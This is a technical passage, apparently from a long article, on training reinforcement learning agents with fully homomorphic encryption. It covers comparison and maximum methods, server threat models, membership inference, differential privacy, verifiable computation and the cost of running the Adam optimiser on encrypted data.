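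Choosing among more actions takes more comparisons. Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, describe two standard methods. A tournament pairs the numbers off and keeps the winners, so 16 actions take 15 comparisons in four successive rounds. A league compares every number with every other, which takes 120 comparisons, and the largest number wins all 15 of its comparisons. *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS* (2024) reports a method that never needs more than two comparisons in succession, however many numbers there are.

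Avitan and colleagues avoid comparisons altogether. Their method, CutMax, takes a list of numbers $x_i$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and replaces each by

$$\left(\frac{x_i - \mu}{c\,\sigma} + 1\right)^p$$

where $c$ is a constant and $p$ an odd number. Values above the mean become larger than 1 before the power is applied, so the power inflates them. Values below the mean shrink. Suppose that four actions have estimated returns of −2, −4, −5 and −5. With $c = 5$ and $p = 11$, one round turns these into about 22.4, 1, 0.14 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum gives 94.6%, 4.2%, 0.6% and 0.6%, which clearly marks the first action as the best. Three or four rounds are enough even for the vocabulary of a language model, where the method was 24 to 35 times faster than earlier ones. A heating controller with four actions would gain less, since a tournament among four takes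 only two rounds. CutMax also still needs a division and an inverse square root, the function that makes Adam difficult.

The household can avoid the problem when choosing an action, because the server can send all the estimates back for it to compare. It is harder to avoid when the maximum is part of the learning rule. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, it updates the estimate:

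$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. Every update includes a maximum, and the server needs that maximum in encrypted form to continue.

A related algorithm, SARSA, replaces the maximum with the estimate for whichever action the agent takes next. Suppose the current estimate is −3, the reward is −2, and the next state's estimates are 0 for "off" and −1 for "on". With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning moves the estimate to −2.5. If the agent tries "on" next, SARSA moves it to −2.95. SARSA doesn't need to compare estimates, which is why Suh and Tanaka chose it in 2020. But its estimates reflect the agent's experiments as well as its best choices, so it is only guaranteed to find the best policy if the agent experiments less and less over time.

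*Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption* (Suh and Tanaka, 2025) still names comparison as a key challenge for learning a policy under FHE, but it affects some algorithms less than others. A network that outputs a water temperature directly has no list of actions to compare, although the server or the user may still have to keep the temperature within safe limits.

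### Activation functions and long chains of updates

Training needs the slope of each activation function as well as its value. ReLU's slope is 0 below zero and 1 above it, so computing it requires another comparison. Building the network with a simple polynomial from the start, instead of approximating ReLU afterwards, is one way to avoid this. Mihara uses $z^2 + z$, as did an earlier encrypted training system, *ReBoot*. This polynomial takes one level, and its slope is $2z + 1$.

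The polynomial $z^2 + z$ grows quickly. An input of 10 gives 110, and an input of 100 gives 10,100. In one of Mihara's test runs, some values exceeded the conservative range for bootstrapping, and the errors increased. Someone with a fixed dataset can reduce this risk by rescaling the data before training. But a learning agent keeps reaching new states as its policy changes, so the household can't check all the inputs in advance, and the server can't read them.

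Long chains of updates also use up levels. In a hypothetical case where an update takes 7 levels and a refreshed ciphertext has 16, the server can make two updates before it has to refresh the weights. The number of levels left does not depend on the data, so the server can plan when to refresh without decrypting anything. Mihara compares refreshing after every update with waiting until too few levels remain for the next one.

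Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, which is that the agent learns partly from its own estimates. In the Q-learning rule, the new value of $Q$ depends on other values of $Q$, so an error in one spreads to the rest. For a related method that stores its estimates in a table, Suh and Tanaka proved in 2021 that if encryption adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each round, the error in the final values is at most

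$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This is ten times the error of a single round when $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hundred times when $\gamma = 0.99$. That is reassuring because CKKS errors can be very small. However, the proof assumes that the user decrypts the estimates in each round, and it does not cover neural networks.

### Sending values back to the user

Some published designs leave the hardest steps to the user, as Feng and Nekouei did with their airflow limits. When the user re-encrypts the values, they regain all their levels, so the server doesn't need bootstrapping. According to Suh and colleagues, earlier encrypted reinforcement learning relied on the user in this way because approximating a minimum or maximum well takes so many multiplications.

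To save time, the algorithm by Garcelon and colleagues recalculates its estimates only when it has gathered enough new information. The server can test this condition under encryption but can't read the result, so it cannot determine on its own whether to recalculate. It sends the value to a user to decrypt, after masking it so that the user does not learn about other people's data.

Masking works for arithmetic too. Garcelon and colleagues suggest it for inverting matrices, and the same idea works for single numbers. If the server needs $1/x$ and the hidden $x$ is 0.1, it multiplies the ciphertext by a random number, say 7, and sends it to the user. The user decrypts 0.7, calculates $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ and sends that back encrypted. The server multiplies by 7 and gets an encryption of 10, whereas the three-level polynomial in the earlier division example gave 5.7 for the same $x$. However,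 Garcelon and colleagues point out that the server then needs a way to check the user's calculation.

One drawback of these refreshes is the data traffic. With the settings that Cheon and colleagues used to compute $x^{1024}$, a fresh ciphertext is two polynomials of 32,768 coefficients with 440 bits each, or about 3.6 megabytes. It shrinks to about 0.33 megabytes once its ten levels are used up. Each refresh therefore requires downloading 0.33 megabytes and uploading 3.6. Over 1,000 updates with a refresh after each, the traffic is about 3.9 gigabytes for every ciphertext of weights, and a large network needs many such ciphertexts.

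The user's computer also has to do more work. In the 2020 system of Suh and Tanaka, the user sent data in batches of 1,000 steps. Preparing and encrypting each batch took 63% of the total processing time, and decrypting and decoding the result took another 7%, leaving less than a third for the cloud. Suh and Tanaka acknowledge that the burden on the user makes cloud control less appealing, though a deep network would give the cloud far more to do than their very simple learning rule did.

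Pirillo and Colombo (2025), in *ReBoot*, reject re-encryption for commercial services because of the communication it requires and its running costs, and use bootstrapping instead. That makes good sense for a fixed dataset, because without re-encryption the user can upload the data and switch the computer off. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, since the household already exchanges ciphertexts with the server in every round. Re-encryption still adds traffic, work and waiting to each round, but bootstrapping also takes time. Mihara measured 0.47 seconds for one refresh on a graphics card.

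The wait can be long even without refreshes. In 2021, using software without bootstrapping, Garcelon and colleagues needed 20 hours and 39 minutes to run 130 steps of a toy problem with two possible actions, or about nine and a half minutes per step. That would be acceptable for a heating system that makes one decision an hour, and the hardware and algorithms have improved a great deal since.

### What the UTS statement leaves open

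UTS does not name the learning algorithm in its statement, so it is unclear whether the server has to find a maximum, or how it does so. The "decision" that comes back could be a finished choice or a list of scores for the user to compare. UTS also doesn't give the network size or activation function, which largely determine how many levels each update takes.

UTS's short summary mentions no server output other than decisions. The server may bootstrap its own ciphertexts, but the summary could also have left out an exchange of intermediate values. The redesigned Adam optimiser is consistent with either possibility, because an optimiser that works on encrypted numbers still needs a source of fresh levels.

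In every round, the user must at least encrypt the system information and decrypt a decision. UTS doesn't specify how long this takes, how much data it involves, how many rounds the agent needs, or what sort of computer the user must have.

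## What the encryption protects and what it leaves exposed

According to UTS, the encrypted agent learns while "maintaining full data confidentiality". That is true only if the user alone has the secret key, nobody can break the encryption scheme, the server receives only ciphertexts, and no information leaks in another way.

The protection also depends on how the server behaves. Cryptographers often assume an *honest-but-curious* server. *Towards realistic privacy-preserving deep learning over encrypted medical data* (Cabrero-Holgueras and Pastrana, 2023) defines this as one that follows the protocol and doesn't tamper with the data, but tries to learn as much as it can from what it handles. For example, a heating provider might train the agent as promised while an employee studies every message. The UN's handbook on privacy-preserving computation (2023) describes two more dangerous kinds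 of adversary: a *covert* one, which breaks the protocol but is limited by wanting to stay unnoticed, and a *malicious* one, which breaks it without caring who notices.

UTS doesn't specify which kind of server its claim covers. The natural starting assumption is an honest-but-curious server, since most protocols based on homomorphic encryption are provably secure only against that kind, according to the UN handbook.

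### The key and the scheme

In the loop that UTS describes, the user encrypts the data and decrypts the decisions locally, so the server doesn't need the secret key. *Is Homomorphic Encryption-Based Deep Learning Secure Enough?* (Shin, Choi and Choi, 2021) considers a different arrangement, in which a trusted intermediary has the key. The client sends readable data to the intermediary, which encrypts it for the cloud and later decrypts the result. The homomorphic encryption protects the data from the cloud, but not from the intermediary or from anyone who breaks into the client's connection to the intermediary.

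A commercial heating service could end up with this arrangement. Managing keys is a nuisance, so the provider might offer an app that generates the key and stores a backup with the provider. The encryption would work the same way, but the provider could use the backup key to read all the data.

Households that train a shared network have a similar problem if they all use one key, because any household that obtains the others' ciphertexts can decrypt their readings. In *Federated Learning Architecture*, Karatas, Ertug and colleagues (2026) warn about this risk when several participants train a model together.

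The scheme's security depends on the ring-LWE assumption and on a dimension large enough for the length of the modulus. The international standards body ISO is drafting a standard for CKKS that includes parameters for various security levels. Voting on the draft closed on 27 March 2026. UTS's statement does not include the parameters for its own system.

The guarantee also requires that an attacker find out nothing about decrypted results, a condition that matters for reinforcement learning. As long as this holds, an attacker without the key learns nothing from a ciphertext, even after seeing encryptions of any messages it chooses. The UN handbook warns that even innocuous reactions, such as asking to repeat a run or refusing to pay for the service, can reveal information about a result. In the worst case, a server that misbehaves and watches for reactions can recover the secret key. The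 handbook therefore advises users not to react to a decrypted result in any way the provider can observe.

That advice is hard to apply to a reinforcement learning agent, because the user has to decrypt each decision to act on it. The household can encrypt its reports of the effects so that the server can't read them. However, in the UTS design, the loop continues until the system performs well enough, and the provider can see when the messages stop. An honest-but-curious server learns little from this beyond how long training took. The household could reveal less to a dishonest server by fixing the number of rounds in advance and keeping to that schedule regardless of what it decrypts.

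### What the server can observe without the key

The provider knows how large the network is, how many ciphertexts arrive, and when. If a thermostat saves bandwidth by sending readings only when someone is at home, the provider can tell from the message times when the home is occupied, which is what the household encrypted its CO₂ readings to hide.

Cerf describes a broader version of this problem in cloud storage, where the pattern of which encrypted records someone accesses, and when, can leak information. Ioannis Demertzis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, works on *oblivious computation*, which hides that pattern. The messaging app Signal adopted his method in 2021 to help users find their contacts privately.

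Training under FHE already has some of this protection. Since the server can't branch on encrypted values, it performs the same operations in the same order for a cold house as for a warm one. It also can't choose which past experiences to learn from based on their contents. The remaining exposure is mostly the timing of the user's messages, which the household can hide by sending one ciphertext of the same size every hour, whether or not anyone is home. With the 3.6-megabyte ciphertexts from the earlier example, this would use about 86 megabytes a day.

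Computers can also leak secrets through their power use, electromagnetic emissions and response times. These *side channels* matter most on the household's own controller, which handles the key and the readable data. The server can't leak a temperature this way because it never has one in readable form.

Encryption also can't hide the physical effects of the agent's decisions. Neighbours may hear the heat pump start. If the company training the agent also supplies the electricity, it may be able to tell from the meter when the heating is on. UTS's claim concerns the information the user shares with the agent, so these leaks don't contradict it, but they matter to a household that wants to keep its routine private.

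### What a trained policy gives away

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use a letter to distinguish two kinds of privacy. *Input privacy* means that someone can process information without seeing it, as the post office does when it carries a letter in a sealed envelope. *Output privacy* means that the person who opens the envelope can't deduce more from the letter than its writer meant to tell them. Homomorphic encryption provides input privacy, as the envelope does. Cabrero-Holgueras and Pastrana likewise note that it guarantees input privacy but not the output privacy of the model.

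In UTS's loop, the household both supplies the data and receives the decisions, so output privacy matters little until someone else uses or observes the policy. That could happen if the household sells the house with the trained controller in it, or lets the provider install a decrypted copy in other homes. Zhou, the doctoral student in the University of Maryland article, warns that FHE protects data only during training, and that a model can still leak sensitive information after someone decrypts and deploys it.

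A network can leak information about the data it learned from because its weights depend on that data. Ideally, it would learn only general patterns. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, give the example of learning that people with a sweet tooth are more likely to develop diabetes, rather than that a particular man has it. But large networks can also memorise individual examples.

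*Membership inference is* an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. It is possible because models tend to be more confident or more accurate on their training examples. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a policy only on patients with sepsis, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data knows that the person had sepsis.

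Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) were the first to test this on deep reinforcement learning, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed an attacker who can watch a trained policy act but can't look inside the network. In three simulated control tasks, they could tell with more than 84% accuracy whether a given *trajectory*, a whole sequence of states, actions and rewards, was in the training data. For groups of trajectories, accuracy exceeded 97%. Policies that had earned more reward during training leaked more, so training an agent longer to make it useful may also make it less private.

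Robots can leak information about their training data in the same way. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They trained each model on half of a set of demonstrations and held back the other half. For one model, the generated movements alone were enough to tell almost perfectly which demonstrations had been used in training. Such models are unusually exposed because developers often train them for many passes over small datasets. An agent that learns from a single house would also have a small dataset, although it would learn by trial and error instead of copying demonstrations.

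With only one household, however, it is already clear whose data trained the agent, so what the policy reveals about that home matters more than membership inference. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) showed that someone who can query a trained policy, without seeing inside it, may be able to infer sensitive characteristics of its training environment. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivORL*, mention earlier work that recovered map information from trained agents. Even without sophisticated analysis, a heating policy's schedule could show a new owner when the previous occupants were usually at home.

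Keeping the network encrypted doesn't fully protect the training data if the service is open to the public. Shin and colleagues point out that anyone who can submit inputs and receive readable answers can still try to learn about the training data from them.

### How differential privacy limits the leak

Differential privacy is a guarantee that a result would have been almost as likely without any one person's data. Gong and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible results,

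$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

Here $M$ could be the whole training process, which outputs the finished policy. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The $\delta$ term allows for a chance, usually tiny, that the limit set by $\varepsilon$ fails.

Suppose $\delta$ is zero and a result has a 10% chance of occurring without your record. With your record included, its chance is at most about 11% if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and at most about 27% if $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the formula sets no useful limit in this case. "Differentially private" therefore means little without a stated value of $\varepsilon$.

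Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and further analysis of the result can't weaken it. It requires randomness, which a common method of training networks supplies by limiting the size of each example's gradient, so that no single example can change the weights much, and then adding random noise. Each noisy update reveals a little more about the data, so the total $\varepsilon$ grows during training. By the simplest rule, 100 updates with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each add up to $\varepsilon = 1$, though more careful accounting gives a lower total.

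Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what counts as one record. In one example from Gong and colleagues, a doctor adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin and records the response, which is a single step. In another, a driver records every turn and stop between home and work. Hiding one turn would not hide the trip, so the driver needs protection for the whole trajectory.

The decisions themselves also create a conflict between privacy and usefulness. The right decision for a house depends on that house's temperature, yet ordinary differential privacy would require the decision to stay almost the same if the household's data changed. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) therefore adopts a version called *joint differential privacy*, which exempts the decisions a user receives about their own case but still requires that the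 final policy and everyone else's decisions barely depend on that user's data. The protection holds even if all the other users share their information with each other, as long as that user doesn't disclose their own decisions.

Differential privacy suits a service with many customers, but it does much less for a controller trained on one house. If each day is a record, it can hide one unusual Tuesday but not a routine repeated over a hundred Tuesdays, because the $\varepsilon$ for a hundred records together is a hundred times larger. The household wouldn't want it to hide that routine, since a controller that ignored the routine would heat the rooms at the wrong times.

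The noise also affects performance. In maze tasks, agents that learned from the differentially private data of Gong and colleagues scored an average of 51.9 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 69.3 at $\varepsilon = 10$. Wang and colleagues trained an agent to choose treatments for sepsis with $\varepsilon = 8$. For mildly and moderately ill patients, its choices resembled those of an agent trained without noise, but for the most severely ill, it chose larger doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, since doctors also gave these patients high doses, and suggest that noise encouraged the agent to explore. But nothing in the method steers such changes toward better treatment, so a change for the sickest patients could just as easily have been harmful.

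NIST, the US standards institute, advises that small groups may need more noise because they stand out more, and says there is "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness. Deep reinforcement learning has also had less attention than other areas. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) proposes an algorithm that protects whole trajectories, and describes earlier work as failing to handle deep reinforcement learning convincingly even in fairly simple settings.

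### Whether the server did the work

Encryption can hide data from a server without ensuring that the server runs the computation correctly. A provider could skip half the updates to save money, or return an encrypted decision that the network didn't produce, and the household would still receive a valid ciphertext.

*Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) calls this a dangerous gap in systems based on homomorphic encryption. It can also affect confidentiality. The property that lets a server compute on ciphertexts also lets it alter them, and researchers have shown that in some settings such tampering can expose the secret key. Yet most research assumes that the server follows the protocol, according to *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025).

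Reinforcement learning gives the household a rough check, because the household measures the rewards itself. If the bedrooms are still cold after a month of training, something is wrong. The household can also reject dangerous decisions, such as any water temperature outside the range from 25 to 45 °C. But it can't tell whether the provider is cutting corners or the agent is learning slowly.

A better solution is for the server to send a short mathematical proof that it carried out the agreed computation. The user can check this proof with far less work than repeating the computation. But the most efficient proof systems use arithmetic that doesn't match that of CKKS ciphertexts, and they handle steps such as rescaling poorly. The ciphertexts are also very large, so there is much more to prove than for the same calculation on unencrypted numbers.

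Cascudo and colleagues have made such proofs much faster. In 2025, an earlier version of their approach needed an estimated 25 seconds and 48 processor threads to prove one multiplication. They estimate that the new version can prove a small network's entire computation, with 48 to 192 ciphertext multiplications, in minutes on a single thread. But these networks only make predictions, and their multiplicative depth is only 2. The hypothetical training update in the earlier example has a depth of 7, and training repeats such updates hundreds or thousands of times.

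### Data that nobody can inspect

If a thermometer breaks and reports 21 °C all winter, an engineer at an ordinary cloud service could plot the readings, see a flat line and call the customer. With FHE, fresh randomness makes each encryption of 21 look different, so the engineer sees what looks like noise. Meanwhile, the agent learns that heating doesn't change the temperature and that the best policy is to save electricity.

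Readings outside the expected range can do more damage, because polynomial approximations such as the one for ReLU are inaccurate there. One faulty reading could ruin the encrypted weights without the server detecting it.

The user's software has to catch these faults before it encrypts the data. This returns some of the work of running a machine learning system to the household, which may have hired a provider to avoid it. Writing good checks in advance is also harder than looking at the data when something goes wrong.

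Trask and colleagues describe a tension between privacy and verification, in which the less people can see, the harder it is for them to trust what they receive. Cryptography can reduce this tension. A digital signature can show that a reading came from a particular thermometer, and a *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a hidden number lies between, say, −30 and 50 without revealing it. But the broken thermometer would pass both tests, because its wrong readings do come from that thermometer and fall within a plausible range.

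If many households train one policy, bad data from one of them can harm the others. The provider can't look through the readings to find out whose sensor is broken or whether somebody is sending false data on purpose.

### Other methods and how they combine

FHE is one of several ways to compute with private data. Another is *federated learning*, which Google introduced in 2016 and which keeps the raw data on each participant's device. Each device trains its own copy of the network and sends only the changes in the weights to a server, which combines them. Karatas and colleagues point out that those changes can still reveal sensitive information. Federated learning also requires participants to do the training themselves, so it poorly suits a household that uses the cloud because its own computer is too weak.

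*Secure multiparty computation* splits each number into random-looking shares and gives them to different servers. For example, a household could split 18.5 °C into 731.2 and −712.7, and 20.0 °C into −405.1 and 425.1. It would send the first share of each to one company and the second to another. The companies add up their shares and get 326.1 and −287.6. These add up to the correct total, 38.5, although neither company has seen a temperature. Real systems choose shares so that each one reveals nothing by itself. The companies have to exchange messages to multiply, and they can recover the temperatures if they secretly pool their shares.

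| Method | What it hides | From whom | What the user has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE | The data, intermediate values and encrypted results | The server doing the computation | The scheme is secure, the key stays secret, and the server follows the protocol | Heavy computation and large ciphertexts |
| Federated learning | The raw data, but not everything the weight changes reveal | The central server and other participants | Nobody extracts private data from the weight changes | Training on every participant's device, and regular communication |
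| Secure multiparty computation | The data and intermediate values | Each of the computing parties | Not too many of the parties collude | Frequent messages between the parties |
| Differential privacy | How much any one record affected the result | Anyone who sees the result | Whoever adds the noise does it correctly and protects the original data | Less accurate results |

With differential privacy, users don't have to trust the recipient if they add noise to their own data before sending it. But according to the UN handbook, this generally reduces accuracy more than adding noise once to a combined result. A controller that receives a deliberately wrong room temperature every hour will also make worse decisions.

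Many of these weaknesses arguably concern threats that FHE was never meant to address. ISO's draft international standard for FHE explicitly excludes from its scope checking that the server computed the function correctly. UTS refers to privacy "throughout the entire learning and decision-making process", which doesn't promise anything about what happens if the user later shares the policy. FHE does keep an honest but curious server from reading the data if the user keeps the key. But a reader could easily take the word "full" to cover cheating servers, message timing and finished policies as well.

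The UN handbook says that no known technique completely solves the privacy problem, and that a serious system has to combine several. Kristin Lauter, who collaborated with UTS on the encrypted agent, was one of the handbook's reviewers. Differential privacy is the most obvious addition to FHE, because it limits what the result reveals while encryption protects the computation. According to NIST, combining differential privacy with cryptographic methods such as FHE can better protect data that must stay confidential at its source. Zhou's group at the University of Maryland has used the combination for encrypted training. Karatas and colleagues combined both methods with federated learning and report no significant loss of accuracy, but they tested prediction tasks on two medical datasets and one from a bank, not reinforcement learning.

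Each addition has drawbacks, and some of them interact. Proofs of correct computation take longer when the encrypted computation is deeper. Noise for differential privacy makes training less accurate, on top of any errors from CKKS and polynomial approximation. If the provider trains one policy for many households, someone still has to decide who holds the key.

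## Why the Adam optimiser is hard to run on encrypted data

To train a neural network, the server keeps adjusting its weights until some measure of its mistakes, the *loss*, is small. For an agent that estimates returns, the loss could be the squared gap between its estimate and a better one that includes the latest reward. Gradient descent is the simplest training rule. It changes each weight $\theta$ by

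$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, g$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and $\alpha$ is the *learning rate*, a small number that an engineer picks in advance. If increasing the weight would increase the loss, $g$ is positive and the weight goes down. When the server calculates $g$ from a random batch of experience instead of all of it, the method is *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD.

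This rule suits encrypted data because the server knows $\alpha$, so the update takes one multiplication by a known number and one subtraction. Calculating $g$ takes most of the computation.

The drawback is that all the weights share one learning rate. In the first layer, a weight's gradient is proportional to the reading it multiplies, so a weight attached to the hour of the day (0 to 23) tends to have larger gradients than one attached to humidity written as a fraction. An engineer can fix this by rescaling the readings, but similar imbalances arise in deeper layers, where there are no readings to rescale. If two weights have gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, gradient descent with $\alpha = 0.001$ moves the first by 0.0001 and the second by 0.000001. A learning rate a hundred times higher would move the second weight by 0.0001, but it could make the first overshoot.

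### How Adam chooses its steps

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, addressed this by giving each weight its own step size, based on its recent gradients. The algorithm tracks two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The suggested settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Roughly speaking, $m$ reflects the last ten gradients and $v$ the last thousand.

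Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects this bias by dividing each by the share of the average that real gradients have filled so far:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}$$

It then updates the weight:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Here is the first step for the two weights above, again with $\alpha = 0.001$:

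| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient $g_1$ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Average gradient $m_1$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Average square $v_1$ | 0.00001 | 0.000000001 |
| Corrected $\hat m_1$ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Corrected $\hat v_1$ | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| $\sqrt{\hat v_1}$ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Size of Adam's step | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Size of gradient descent's step | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

Adam moves both weights by almost exactly $\alpha$, though $\epsilon$ makes the second weight's step smaller by about one part in 100,000. Without the bias corrections, both steps would be 3.16 times as large.

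Later steps also depend on whether successive gradients have the same sign. If the first weight's next gradient is −0.1, the two gradients nearly cancel in $\hat m$, while $\hat v$ stays at 0.01 because squaring removes the sign. The second step is then about a nineteenth of the size of the first. Kingma and Ba consider this useful, since conflicting gradients indicate that the right direction is uncertain.

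Most of Adam's update is easy to compute under encryption. The running averages need only additions, multiplications by known numbers and one squaring. The divisors in the bias corrections depend only on the step number $t$, which the server knows, so it can calculate their reciprocals in plaintext and multiply by them. The only hard step is dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, because $\hat v_t$ is encrypted.

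### Why reinforcement learning uses adaptive steps

*Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) explains that a reinforcement learning agent's data and the values it is trying to match both keep changing during training, because the agent collects its own data and learns partly from its own estimates.

These changes affect the size of the gradients. Suppose the heating agent has always left the heating off at night, and its estimates for cold bedrooms have become quite accurate, so its gradients are small. Then the policy changes, and the agent encounters warm bedrooms at dawn for the first time. Its estimates for these are poor, so the gradients jump. A fixed learning rate that suited the small gradients may now be far too high.

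Adam adjusts automatically to the scale of the gradients. If every gradient becomes a hundred times larger, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ both eventually grow a hundredfold, so the step size ends up the same. Kingma and Ba say that Adam suits problems whose objective changes over time.

The adjustment takes time, though, because $v$ averages over a much longer period than $m$. Ellis and colleagues work out what happens if a steady gradient suddenly becomes $k$ times larger late in training. After $n$ updates with the new gradient, the step, as a multiple of $\alpha$, is

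$$\frac{\beta_1^{\,n} + k\,(1-\beta_1^{\,n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{\,n} + k^2(1-\beta_2^{\,n})}}$$

With the usual settings and $k = 100$, the first step after the jump is about 3.3 times its intended size, and the twelfth is about 6.6 times. The steps then slowly shrink back to normal.

Ellis and colleagues reduce this overshoot by resetting the step number $t$ to zero whenever the agent's target changes, while keeping both averages. On ten Atari games, agents trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a deep network, reached 65.7% of human-level performance with this change and 28.8% with standard Adam. Adam is therefore common in reinforcement learning but not ideal, and an encrypted agent that reproduced it perfectly would also overshoot.

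### Why the inverse square root costs so much

Ignoring $\epsilon$, dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is the same as multiplying by the inverse square root, $1/\sqrt{\hat v}$. This equals 1 when $\hat v = 1$ and rises to 10,000 when $\hat v = 0.00000001$. Both inputs are plausible, since they correspond to steady gradients of 1 and 0.0001.

The server has to replace the function with a polynomial, which is difficult because of the function's shape. The output never exceeds 100 between $\hat v = 0.0001$ and $\hat v = 1$, which is 99.99% of the interval, but it rises from 100 to 10,000 in the remaining 0.01%. A polynomial needs a high degree to stay almost flat for so long and then rise so steeply.

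Adam is meant to keep weights with small gradients from moving too slowly, and an inaccurate polynomial brings that problem back. If the polynomial gives 100 where the answer should be 10,000, a weight with a gradient of 0.0001 moves a hundred times too slowly.

*Fast and Accurate Homomorphic Softmax Evaluation* (Cho, Hanrot and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, for inputs between $1/A$ and 1, a well-chosen polynomial needs a degree of about $\sqrt{A}/10$ to give a rough first answer that another method can refine. Here $A$ is 100 million, so the degree is about 1,000, which takes ten levels. Since $\hat v$ is an average of squares, $\sqrt{A}$ is the ratio of the largest gradient to the smallest. If that ratio becomes ten times larger, so does the degree, which adds three or four levels.

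The refinement uses Newton's method, which improves a guess $y$ for $1/\sqrt{x}$ by replacing it with

$$\frac{y\,(3 - x y^2)}{2}$$

This is a polynomial, and each round takes two levels. For $x = 0.04$, the correct answer is 5. A first guess of 4 becomes 4.72, then 4.977, then 4.9998. But a first guess of 10 becomes −5 and stays there, because −5 also solves the equation that the method is solving. In Adam, that wrong sign would move the weight in the direction that increases the loss. Guesses that are far too low still converge to the correct answer, but slowly. For $x = 0.00000001$, starting from 1 takes about 25 rounds, or 50 levels, to get within 1% of 10,000.

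Practical systems therefore combine polynomial approximation with Newton's method. *PP-STAT* (2025), a framework for encrypted statistics, uses a polynomial of degree 510, which takes 9 levels, followed by six rounds of Newton's method, which take another 12, for a total of 21. In the two software libraries that *HE-DAP* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined, a ciphertext has only 11 or 12 levels after bootstrapping, so the server must bootstrap it again partway through a single inverse square root.

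Park and colleagues found that the best combination of polynomial and bootstrapping frequency depends on the machine. On a graphics processor, the degree-510 polynomial took 481 milliseconds and a bootstrapping took 81, so a simpler polynomial with more frequent bootstrapping was faster. On an ordinary processor running the other library, bootstrapping was the slower operation, which favoured the high-degree polynomial. Choosing the settings for each machine made the calculation up to 2.35 times as fast.

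These timings are manageable for a small network. With the settings Park and colleagues used, a ciphertext has 32,768 slots, so one calculation could handle all the weights of a modest heating controller. A network with a million weights would need 31 ciphertexts. In principle, a small agent could run ordinary Adam under encryption in perhaps a second or two per update, if the server had a reliable range for $\hat v$ in advance.

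That condition is hard to meet in reinforcement learning. The jumps that make adaptive steps useful to the heating agent also make its $\hat v$ hard to predict. *HEFT* (2022), which describes a system for matching people by encrypted biometric data, also uses a polynomial for inverse square roots. It skips any training sample outside the polynomial's range, but a server working with encrypted gradients can't identify which values to skip.

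Very small values are a problem even inside the range, because CKKS is approximate. The softmax algorithm of Cho and colleagues, which repeatedly calculates inverse square roots, is accurate to about 20 binary digits on average, an error of roughly one in a million. An error of that size in $\hat v$ would be a hundred times as large as a true value of 0.00000001. The server can scale small values up before calculating with them, but only if they are known to be small.

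### Training without the square root

The obvious alternative to Adam is gradient descent. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes a version that uses only additions and multiplications. It replaces both the activation functions and the slope of the loss at the network's output with polynomials. This gives the exact gradient of a slightly different loss, so training proceeds as it would for an ordinary network, but on that loss instead of the original.

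*Quadratic Gradient* (2022) calls Adam "often impractical" under homomorphic encryption because of its repeated inversions and square roots. The paper's method uses a form of gradient descent that carries some of each step's momentum into the next, and it trains logistic regression, a much simpler model than a deep network. It also adjusts the step for each weight, but the numbers needed for this depend only on the dataset, so the data owner can calculate them once before encrypting anything. A reinforcement learning agent has no complete dataset from which to calculate them in advance.

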